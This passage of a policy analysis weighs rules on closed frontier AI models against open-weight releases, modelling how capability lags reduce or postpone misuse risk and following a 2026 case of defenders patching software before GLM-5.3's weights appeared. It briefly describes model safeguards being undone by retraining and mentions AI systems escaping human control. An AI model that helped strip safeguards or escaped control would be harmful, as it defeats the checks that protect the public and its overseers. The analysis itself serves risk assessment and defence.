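The benefit becomes small if open-weight models are very likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that with three to ten frontier developers, the risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply disputes this with an example of three developers that each have an independent 80% chance. If that means the chance of causing a catastrophe, making one developer safe lowers the total risk only from 99.2% to 96%. But if each developer has a 1% chance, making one safe removes about a third of the risk. Much of the disagreement over a rule for closed developers may therefore come from different estimates of how likely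 everyone else is to cause a catastrophe.

### Does the rule achieve nothing?

The argument that open models will catch up, so the rule achieves nothing, is about misuse, and it rests on five premises:

1. An open-weight model will be as good as the closed model at the harmful task.
2. The same people will be able to get it.
3. They will have enough computing power to run it.
4. It will have no safeguards that stop them.
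5. Defences will be no better than they were when the closed model appeared.

A similar general score doesn't guarantee equal ability at the harmful task. Kimi K3 fell short in the exploit tests, though GLM-5.3 came close a month later. Open-weight developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some experiments. In one experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but another attempt, with gpt-oss, was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones. The premise that open-weight models will also catch up at harmful tasks is therefore more likely to hold for hacking than for biology, though a single capable developer that doesn't filter is enough to make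 it true.

Anyone can download open weights, so "equal access" is, if anything, an understatement. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the release of Meta's first Llama model as evidence that developers struggle to enforce limits on who gets the weights. Hosting sites can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find another copy.

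Some attacks need much more computing power than others. Advice on a failed experiment takes very little. The July attack used hundreds of agents, and some of the reasoning budgets in that test were far larger than OpenAI's public products allow. Few people could repeat an attack of that size with a downloaded model.

But users of a closed model pay for computing power too, and in AISI's simulated attack the open-weight models cost less to run. The expense therefore limits the size of an attack but preserves little of the rule's advantage. The rule may keep a small advantage against people who have to rent computing power, because specialised model hosts know which models they are running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these hosts to monitor use.

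The premise about safeguards is close to true for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them hard enough. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it for harmful uses and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is reassuring about one model from August 2025, but it doesn't show that safeguards would hold on a more capable one.

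How much risk returns at the end of the lag also depends on how well the closed model's safeguards worked. If people could already jailbreak it, the rule was keeping less from them, so less risk returns. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer without checking how well their safeguards work. Closed developers also used many of these safeguards before any law required them, so only part of the protection comes from the rule.

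If the argument fails in cybersecurity, the most likely reason is better defences, because software companies can fix flaws during the lag. In biology, defences may hardly have changed by the time open-weight models catch up. CSIS notes that the United States had not finished updating its framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA a year after the update was due.

All five premises could hold for a well-funded hacker attacking software that nobody has patched. Even then, the argument shows only that the rule stops reducing this kind of misuse once the open-weight model is released. It does not account for the risk the rule avoids during the lag, or for accidents inside companies with closed models.

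### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open-weight release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues developed the framework for assessing this risk in open models. An assessor first identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor next examines the evidence of added risk and how easily defences could adapt, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

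Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of people without their consent.

The finding on software flaws is from early 2024, long before an open-weight model completed a simulated network attack. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. The framework has held up better than that finding, but it is not enough on its own to assess a frontier rule. It covers intentional misuse, leaves out AI takeover as speculative and provides no way to weigh benefits against risks.

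The first open-weight model with a dangerous ability may add a lot of risk, but the second adds little because attackers already have the first. If a regulator uses the models already available as its only baseline, later developers can therefore pass its assessment with equally dangerous models.

Small increases can also add up. If $R_n$ is the total risk after $n$ releases, the marginal risk of release $n$ is $R_n - R_{n-1}$, and the increase over $N$ releases is

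$$R_N - R_0 = \sum_{n=1}^{N}(R_n - R_{n-1})$$

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Thirty releases could all pass this test and together add three percentage points. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would reveal how much has accumulated. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as a world with only 2023 technology, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous release, because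 nobody can effectively withdraw open weights.

But a fixed baseline can exaggerate the benefit of blocking a release. If ten equally capable models are already available, blocking an eleventh prevents very little harm, however high the total risk has become. A regulator deciding on one release needs to know its marginal risk, while a legislature deciding whether the overall situation is acceptable needs to know the total risk.

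Comparisons made on release day can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier. But an open-weight model that adds little risk at release may add more after others have worked on it.

Closed developers use these comparisons too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company safety policies that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with fewer protections. An open-weight release could therefore lead a closed developer to relax its safeguards, which would help even casual misusers who would never have set up a downloaded model. A binding rule could prevent this by setting a baseline for measuring risk that excludes other AI models, as the FRONTIER Act partly does.

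## When a delay removes risk and when it only postpones it

Most misuse risk returns when an open-weight model catches up. The benefit of a rule against misuse depends on how much harm it prevents before then and whether anything stays safer afterwards. A simple quantitative model covers both, but nobody has measured most of its inputs. Numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

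### One dangerous capability

The model starts from the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) converts a cumulative hazard of $H$ into a probability of $1 - e^{-H}$. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, but the probability of a catastrophe that year is about 11%, because a catastrophe that happened in March can't happen for the first time in April. For hazards well below 1%, the sum and the probability are almost equal.

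Suppose a closed model gains one dangerous capability, such as breaking into hospital software without expert help. The expected loss that a rule averts is about

$$B = e \times h \times L \times D$$

Here $h$ is the hazard rate that the capability adds if attackers can use it freely, and $e$ is the share of that hazard the rule removes while it works. $L$ is the length of the delay in years, and $D$ is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

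If $e = 0.5$, $h = 0.2\%$ a year, $L = 0.5$ and $D = \$1$ trillion, the chance of a catastrophe during the six months is 0.1% without the rule. The rule halves it to 0.05%, which reduces the expected loss by $0.5 billion (0.05% of $1 trillion).

The rule might also delay the open-weight release, for example by limiting the closed model's outputs. If that delay is three months, $L$ rises to nine months and the benefit rises to $0.75 billion.

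If a calculation ignores open-weight models and assumes that the rule halves the hazard for as long as it is in force, the estimated benefit over ten years is $10 billion, which is twenty times too high. The error comes entirely from using ten years instead of six months, so better estimates of the hazard or the loss would not correct it.

The values of $h$ and $D$ matter just as much, and forecasts of them vary widely. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. This assumes that AI enables many more science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. The added risk is 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, fifty times the $2 billion a year ($h \times D$) in the example. With the same $e$ and $L$, the rule would avert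 $25 billion.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. Both estimates rely heavily on judgement, and no one has measured the lag in biological capabilities to multiply them by. They mainly show that the example's $0.5 billion could be far too low, even if the lag is short.

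### A frontier that keeps moving

Developers don't stop at one dangerous capability. Suppose a new one arrives at the start of each year for ten years, and each raises the annual hazard by another 0.2 percentage points and reaches open-weight models after six months. The rule then averts $0.5 billion for each capability, or $5 billion over the decade.

The analyst who ignores the lag would now count ten years of reduced hazard for the first capability, nine for the second, and so on, for a total of 55 years. At $1 billion a year, that comes to $55 billion, which is eleven times the correct figure.

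Even so, the rule averts as much in the tenth year as in the first. Attackers already have the nine older capabilities by then, but the rule is still keeping the newest one from them. If $H(t)$ is the hazard at time $t$ without the rule, the rule lowers it by

$$e\,[H(t) - H(t-L)]$$

The part in brackets is the hazard that new capabilities have added during the last $L$ years. A short lag can therefore keep reducing risk as long as new frontier capabilities keep adding hazard. If the frontier stops advancing, the reduction in misuse risk falls to zero six months later and stays there.

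The reduction stays the same in absolute terms but shrinks as a share of the total. In the first year, the rule lowers an average hazard of 0.2% by 0.05 percentage points, or a quarter. In the tenth, it lowers a hazard of 2% by the same 0.05 points, or a fortieth. The share would hold steady if the hazard doubled every year. The hazard six months earlier would then always have been about 71% of its current level, so the rule would always remove about 15% of it. However, the remaining hazard would also double every year.

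Adding up ten years of hazard slightly overstates the benefit if the catastrophe can happen only once. In the ten-year example, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 10.4% to 10.0%, a reduction worth about $4.5 billion. The $5 billion figure is right if a second catastrophe could follow the first and cause the same loss.

### Exposure avoided and events postponed

The formula $e \times h \times L \times D$ treats a catastrophe the rule prevents in spring as prevented for good, but attackers can try again once the open-weight model comes out in July. Whether the rule removes risk or only postpones it depends on what happens to the hazard later.

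If the hazard stays constant forever, the catastrophe eventually happens, and a temporary delay only postpones it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) shows that the probability of never having the catastrophe is $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is the hazard added up over all future time. This probability is above zero only if $X$ is finite. A constant hazard makes $X$ infinite, and removing six months of hazard leaves it infinite. At 0.2% a year, the average wait for the catastrophe is 500 years, and a rule that blocked all misuse for six months would make it 500.5 years.

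A postponed loss still counts for less than an immediate one if we discount the future. Suppose a $1 trillion loss is certain on the day attackers get the capability. At a yearly discount rate of $r$, postponing it by $L$ years is worth

$$D\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^{L}}\right)$$

A six-month delay is worth about $14.7 billion at a 3% discount rate and $33.3 billion at 7%, two rates common in US regulatory analysis. The delay is worth nothing without discounting, and a higher rate makes it worth more here because it lowers the present value of the postponed loss.

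Economists face a similar problem when they value temporary carbon removals, such as a forest that absorbs carbon now and releases it when it burns in 50 years. *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions* (Groom and Venmans, 2024) discusses an early formula that values such a removal as today's carbon price minus the discounted carbon price on the day the carbon is released. The value is zero if the carbon price rises at the discount rate, and negative if it rises faster.

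Postponing a catastrophe can also make it worse. Suppose the potential loss grows by 5% a year because hospitals and banks rely on more and more vulnerable software. At a 3% discount rate, postponing the certain loss by six months then raises its present value by about $9.7 billion.

Groom and Venmans show that a temporary carbon removal always has a positive value, because the planet is cooler while the removal lasts, which reduces damage in those years. Critics object that a one-off removal leaves long-run temperatures unchanged. This resembles the objection that a frontier AI rule only postpones risk. Groom and Venmans reply that the temporary cooling still has value, and that temporary removals are equivalent to a permanent one if people keep repeating them.

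The argument about interim benefits also applies to AI, since months without an attack are valuable in themselves. The argument about repetition applies only partly. A forester can plant a new forest to hold the same tonne of carbon, but each new lag protects against a newer capability, while the older capability stays available.

The exposure formula and the discounting formula give very different answers, $0.5 billion and $14.7 billion, because they start from different hazards. A full calculation covers both. With a constant hazard for ever, the exposure formula needs multiplying by roughly

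$$\frac{r}{r+h}$$

A delay does more to postpone a catastrophe, and less to remove the risk, when the catastrophe is more likely. If a rule blocks all misuse for six months and the hazard is 0.2% a year, the exposure formula gives $1 billion and the full calculation, at a 3% discount rate, gives $0.93 billion. The results are close because the catastrophe that eventually comes is, on average, 500 years away, and discounting makes such a distant loss almost irrelevant. At a hazard of 20% a year, the average wait is only five years, so the exposure formula gives $100 billion but the full calculation gives $12.8 billion.

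The hazard may also end, for example because everyone has replaced the vulnerable software. Suppose it lasts 20 years without a delay. If the replacement will be finished on a fixed date whatever the rule does, a six-month delay leaves 19.5 years of exposure and permanently reduces the chance that the catastrophe ever happens from 3.92% to 3.82%. But if people start replacing the software only once attackers have the capability, the 20-year period starts and ends six months later, and the chance stays at 3.92%.

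Gan separates state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model of a given ability exists, from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger model. Gan's step hazard concerns training new models, but a public release could carry a similar one-off risk if attackers rush to use a new tool before anyone has patched against it. Delaying the release would then only postpone that risk.

The table compares these cases for a rule that blocks all misuse for six months, with a loss of $1 trillion.

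| Hazard once attackers have the capability | Chance it ever happens, without the rule | Chance with the rule | Value, no discounting | Value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year for ever | 100% | 100% | $0 | $0.93 billion |
| 0.2% a year, ending on a fixed date 20 years from now | 3.92% | 3.82% | $0.96 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 0.2% a year, ending 20 years after attackers get the capability | 3.92% | 3.92% | $0 | $0.44 billion |
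| One-off chance of 0.2% on release | 0.2% | 0.2% | $0 | $0.03 billion |

The delay makes the catastrophe less likely ever to happen only in the case with the fixed end date. In the other three, it has value only to people who discount the future.

A delay can also postpone a model's benefits, which these figures don't include. Bostrom (2026) weighs those benefits against the risk from the viewpoint of people already alive in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For many settings of his models, he favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

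If the loss is humanity's whole future, $D$ depends on the later hazard, because a future with more dangers is worth less. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on existential risk, calculates this effect for a world with the same extinction risk every century. At 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. By the same reasoning, a rule that halves a constant hazard for six months is worth three months of human existence, however high the hazard is.

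The result is very different if the risk later falls. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Halving this century's risk then adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected survival, two hundred times as much as if the risk stayed at 20%. *High risk, low reward* argues that the evidence for such a fall is weak, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner see good reasons to expect one. Most of a short delay's value for preventing extinction therefore depends on whether the world later becomes safer.

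### Defences that outlast the lag

Better defences are one way to lower the later hazard. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, defined as reducing the expected harm once a capability has spread to a given extent. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

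Suppose defenders use the lag to build something that removes a share $q$ of the hazard after the open-weight release. Let $M$ be the number of years after the release during which they would still have lacked it without the lag. The total benefit is then

$$B = hD\,(eL + qM)$$

The lasting defence is worth more than the lag if $qM > eL$. With $e = 0.5$ and $L = 0.5$, $eL$ is 0.25 years. A defence that removes a quarter of the later hazard ($q = 0.25$) is therefore worth more than the lag if defenders would otherwise have got it more than a year after the release. If they would otherwise have got it three years after the release, the defence adds $1.5 billion to the original $0.5 billion.

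$M$ is easy to overestimate. Suppose a software company finishes a patch in July, just as the open-weight model appears, and the patch removes a quarter of the hazard for ten years, a benefit worth $5 billion. Without the rule, the company might have finished the same patch in October, after the first attacks. In that case, its customers are equally safe from October onward with or without the rule, so $M$ should include only the first three months of the patch, worth $125 million.

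If the company would have finished the patch in April with or without the rule, the patch reduces the rule's benefit. The patch lowers the hazard, so the rule prevents less harm during the last three months of the lag, and its benefit falls from $0.5 billion to about $0.44 billion.

A defence is worth much more if it also works against later capabilities. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the hazard of every later model. In the ten-year example, the total hazard reaches 2% a year by the tenth year. A general defence that removes a quarter of it for that year is worth $5 billion, as much as all ten lags together. Rewriting old software in a safer programming language might provide this kind of general defence, but patching a single flaw would not.

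How much defenders achieve in a given time is the least certain part of the model. In Gan's scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. At that rate, six months of work leaves about a quarter of the original hazard. If the research is 57% as productive, 44% remains. That is the lowest productivity at which Gan's targets for safety and speed could both be met. The scenario concerns companies losing control of their own models, and its inputs come from one forecasting group's judgements. Nobody has measured this productivity for safety research or for defences against misuse.

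Restrictions can also slow defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how long attackers and defenders take to obtain a substitute for a restricted model. In its illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43. After one year, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute, and the defenders have a 50% chance. If a rule delays defenders more than attackers, $q$ can be negative.

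Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly conclude that if the danger from technology in general comes from being at a certain stage, moving through that stage faster can lower the total risk, provided the total is finite. Slowing everyone down would then prolong the danger. On both arguments, a rule works better if it lets defenders use the closed model during the lag while keeping attackers out.

In Commey's baseline, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later scores best, slightly ahead of publishing it at once with safeguards and well ahead of permanent restriction. But the ranking depends on invented inputs. Across thousands of input combinations, permanent restriction scores best in 8% or 32% of cases, depending on how wide a range of values Commey allows.

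### Uncertain lags and sudden catch-up

Nobody knows in advance how long a lag will last. An average lag is good enough for estimating the exposure avoided, because that benefit is proportional to $L$, but it can be badly misleading for defences that take a fixed time to build.

Suppose the lag averages six months but, as Commey assumes for attackers' access, has the same chance of ending in each month if it hasn't ended already. The chance that it lasts at least $t$ months is then $e^{-t/6}$, and half of such lags end within 4.2 months. Compared with a lag of exactly six months, this uncertainty makes defences that would just have met the deadline less likely to be ready in time and gives slower ones a small chance. A patch that takes five months is ready in time 43% of the time instead of always, while the chance for a vaccine that takes a year rises from zero to 14%.

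The time to deploy a defence is uncertain too. If defenders finish at an average rate of $\mu$ per year and attackers get the capability at a rate of $\lambda$, Commey finds that defenders finish first with probability

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}$$

even if the developer never publishes the model. In his baseline, defenders need 4.8 months on average, less than half of the attackers' time, and still lose 28% of the time. In another of his examples, defenders need two years and attackers three months, so defenders win only one time in nine. A longer official period of restricted access would hardly improve those odds, because attackers usually find another way in first.

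Open-weight models can also catch up on several capabilities at once. If an open-weight developer in the ten-year example catches up with the frontier at the start of the sixth year and stays there, the rule averts $2.5 billion, half the original estimate. Theft can close the gap on a single capability. If there is a 20% chance that a thief publishes the closed weights on the first day, the average delay falls from six months to 4.8 months, and the benefit falls to $0.4 billion.

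### Several attackers

Attackers don't all get the capability on the same day, so an analyst should apply the exposure formula to each group $i$ separately:

$$B = D \sum_i e_i h_i L_i$$

Suppose 0.1 percentage points of the 0.2% hazard come from governments that gain access at once, 0.08 points from criminal groups that wait six months, and 0.02 points from casual attackers who wait a year. With $e = 0.5$ for each group, the rule averts $0.3 billion. Assuming a six-month delay for every group gives $0.5 billion, because that includes a delay for governments that doesn't exist.

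One attacker may also have several routes to the same capability, such as stealing the weights, training a rival model or waiting for a foreign release. Commey's model adds the rates of independent routes together, so three routes that each take 18 months on average give an average wait of six months, and a fourth such route cuts it to 4.5 months. Closing one route may therefore delay the attacker less than that route's speed alone would suggest.

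Commey leaves out events that give many attackers access at once, such as an open-weight release. This omission doesn't change the average benefit if each attack causes the same loss. But if many attackers strike in the same week, they may overwhelm defenders who could have handled them one at a time. The loss then grows faster than the number of attacks, and the exposure formula with a fixed $D$ understates the danger after release.

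### Attackers who use the time to prepare

Attackers can also use the lag to prepare. A group that expects an open-weight model in July can spend the spring choosing targets, renting servers and stealing passwords. The rule then only postpones some of the attacks it appears to prevent. If 60% of the seemingly prevented attacks still happen, the benefit in the original example falls from $0.5 billion to about $0.2 billion, plus a few million dollars from the postponement.

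Preparation could even make the delay harmful. If preparation leaves the hazard 10% higher for three years after the release, compared with no rule, the added loss is $0.6 billion, more than the $0.5 billion that the rule averts.

But without the rule, the same group would have had the model since January, and using it for six months might have taught them more. Suppose attackers' practice raises the hazard by 0.1 percentage points for every year they have the model. A rule that blocks all misuse for six months then leaves the hazard 0.05 percentage points lower in every later year until attackers stop improving, which is worth another $0.5 billion a year. Whether the lag helps or hurts in the long run therefore depends partly on how attackers improve. They can rent servers and choose targets without access to the model, but they probably need access to learn how to run a long attack with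 it.

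## What defenders can do with the time: from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Defenders, like attackers, can use a lag to prepare, and a 2026 case gives some figures for how much they get done. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. Anthropic called it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Around August 28, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which produced complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. That gave defenders about 143 days.

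### When the buffer starts and ends

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available. The capability lag ends at the same point but starts when a closed model first has the capability. If the lag is five months, defenders get eight months when testers foresee the capability three months before any model has it, but only three months when nobody outside the company hears about it until two months after the model has it.

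Defenders can therefore gain time from a later open release or an earlier forecast. Toner thinks it is useful that developers keep their newest models private for a while, and she welcomes companies' uplift trials because they make forecasts clearer.

Toner rejects trying to permanently prevent a dangerous capability from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing this by tracking chips, tightly securing model weights and putting safeguards on models. She asks what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The computing power needed for a given AI capability does keep shrinking, so controls on AI would become more invasive and less effective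 every year.

Her argument covers fixed levels of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. It doesn't cover policies aimed at the frontier, where a government only has to follow the few developers with the largest computing clusters. It also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, because she is much less confident that society could adapt to those.

One reply to Toner is that controlling the frontier is enough, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. She accepts that this can partly work in some cases. It works badly when something other than the model limits defenders. For example, even if a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital still has to install the update.

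Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough either. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

### Ways to adapt

Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to AI with climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Their framework follows an attack through three stages: someone uses the AI system, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Defenders can step in before each stage.

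In the hospital software example, better detection and international agreements on prosecution might discourage criminals from trying an attack, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Patching the software makes the attempt fail, which they call defence. If the attack succeeds anyway, backup power and a rehearsed plan for restoring the systems keep patients alive, which they call remedy.

Remedies such as backup generators have an advantage over patches when the lag is uncertain, because they work no matter which flaw the attackers used or which model found it. A patch fixes only one flaw, and defenders have to find that flaw first.

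Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples to aid brainstorming, and they don't rank them or make claims about how well each would work. They describe a cycle that a society has to keep repeating, in which it assesses the risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it helped. Carrying out the response can take longest. Measures against smoking took decades to put in place, even after people widely understood its dangers.

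For a lag to make anyone safer, defenders need an early warning, tools that are good enough, money and staff, and defences they can put in place in time. A shortage of any of these can waste the others. Bernardi and colleagues give an example of a warning that worked. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws.

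### April and May: Project Glasswing

Defenders had clear warning from Mythos Preview. Three weeks after the announcement, Chmura (2026) wrote in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months. Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

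The programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a blog post from late May, describes more than 50 technology partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cloudflare, and scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

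Most of the findings seem to have been real. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the findings they checked as vulnerabilities and rated 62.4% as high or critical in severity. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, and another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Earlier human reviews and automated tests had not caught either one. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the model found flaws that existing methods had missed.

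Some defenders would have found many of the same flaws without Mythos, so not all of the 10,000 vulnerabilities were found because of the model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the bugs Mythos was finding, often at lower cost. Aisle, a security company that sells its own AI product, claimed to outperform Mythos on several tests.

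### From a found flaw to a protected user

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. By late May, according to Intelligibberish, Glasswing had reported 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to the affected software's maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%), and 65 had public advisories, which tell users about a flaw. These figures are second-hand, though unfavorable to Anthropic, which said the process was still at an early stage.

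The 10,000 seem to include bugs that companies such as Cloudflare found in their own systems and can fix without asking anyone, so the 530 are not simply a twentieth of that total. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to the share of the 10,000 that had fixes, but a better one to the share fixed in software that volunteers or small teams maintain.

A finished fix takes about 80 days on average to reach end users, according to CTech. At that speed, a fix had to be ready by June 9 to reach the average user before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

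Maintainers patched 75 flaws in the 50 days from April 7 to late May, or 1.5 a day. At that pace, they would have patched roughly 215 of the 530 flaws (40%) by August 28. Patches take about 80 days to reach users, so typically only the 95 or so finished by June 9 (18%) would have reached users by August 28. The true share could be much higher, because many of the reports had only just arrived in May, or lower, because new reports kept arriving and competed for maintainers' time. The 80-day delay is also a rough average, and a browser that updates itself gets a fix far sooner than a hospital scanner that needs a technician.

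A well-staffed organisation can fix security flaws quickly. Mozilla published 423 security fixes in April, according to Tom's Hardware, which adds that open-source developers can write and distribute a patch within hours.

Smaller projects had a harder time. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about 240 times the old monthly rate. About three-quarters contained something worth looking at, so he couldn't ignore them. They took a huge amount of his time even though he used AI tools to sort them and draft fixes.

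Craig-Wood's reports came from AI-assisted bug hunters in general, not specifically from Glasswing, but the effect on a maintainer is the same. AI has made flaws much easier to find, while a person still has to check each report. Finding more flaws does little good once that person has no time left.

In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies to help maintainers handle vulnerability reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Spread over 10,000 vulnerabilities, that would be $1,250 each. This is small compared with the work required, even considering that the grants were not meant to pay for every fix and that large companies pay for their own.

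### Fixes that warn attackers

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, by comparing the old code with the new, and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take experienced engineers days. The Decoder describes a researcher who needed 30 minutes with the help of a language model.

Attackers can sometimes find a flaw without seeing the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public patch. Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret while they work on it (an embargo), and finders commonly give them 90 days before publishing. This relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, which looks much less safe to assume when many people run similar models on the same code.

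A programme like Glasswing can make some users less safe for a while. Users who install updates on the first day benefit from every fix, but those who wait 80 days spend that time running software with a flaw that attackers may know about. Before Glasswing, possibly nobody knew about it. Attackers don't need a model as strong as Mythos to find the flaw once a fix is out, because the fix shows them roughly where to look. The exposure therefore started during the buffer, months before GLM-5.3.

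Companies have responded by sending fixes to some users first. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes a common arrangement in which paying subscribers or approved members receive the repaired software before the public learns of the flaw. This protects members without giving attackers an early hint. Everyone else stays exposed for longer without knowing it, and a small hospital is less likely to be a member than a large bank.

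How much protection the fixes give depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose defenders have already closed a share $s$ of the flaws that an attacker could find in a target's software. If the attacker finds $k$ of these flaws at random, the chance that at least one still works is

$$1 - s^k$$

If 18% of flaws are patched, a flaw that an attacker finds works 82% of the time. If 90% are patched, it works only 10% of the time, but an attacker who finds ten flaws still has a 65% chance that at least one works. Patching 99% lowers that chance to about 10%. In the formula for the value of a delay, patching a large share of flaws can therefore still reduce the later hazard only slightly.

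The calculation is less discouraging if attackers have to search as hard for each flaw as defenders did, because then $k$ stays small. Defenders also benefit if similar models tend to find the same flaws, because those who search first with Mythos Preview would then fix the flaws that a user of GLM-5.3 is most likely to find.

### Who had access

Glasswing began with large technology companies, though CTech reported in April that both Anthropic and OpenAI were offering access to vetted security teams and open-source maintainers. Vetting keeps attackers out but also delays defenders who are small, foreign or unknown to the companies.

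In June, Washington decided to block foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a general model. (Mythos 5 is a version of it without the cybersecurity safeguards.) Anthropic responded by suspending Fable 5 worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. As the title suggests, the suspension gave customers a reason to consider Chinese models that nobody could switch off.

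Part of Z.ai's case for GLM-5.3 was that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but releasing the weights did give defenders whom Anthropic hadn't chosen a strong model for checking their own code, although attackers got it the same day.

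### August: Z.ai waits two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also started a programme, Open Source Shield, to audit some open-source projects. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

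The two weeks lengthened the whole buffer by about a tenth. That is enough time to test a model and perhaps to fix the worst flaws it finds in a few projects, but far too little for most users to receive those fixes if distribution takes 80 days. The two weeks may have been most useful as a warning, since anyone who read the announcement knew roughly when the weights would arrive and what the model could do.

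Z.ai screened requests, monitored use and limited who could use the most sensitive cyber functions, but these safeguards worked only on its own service, not on downloaded copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable models for exploits. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which people had been using under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it.

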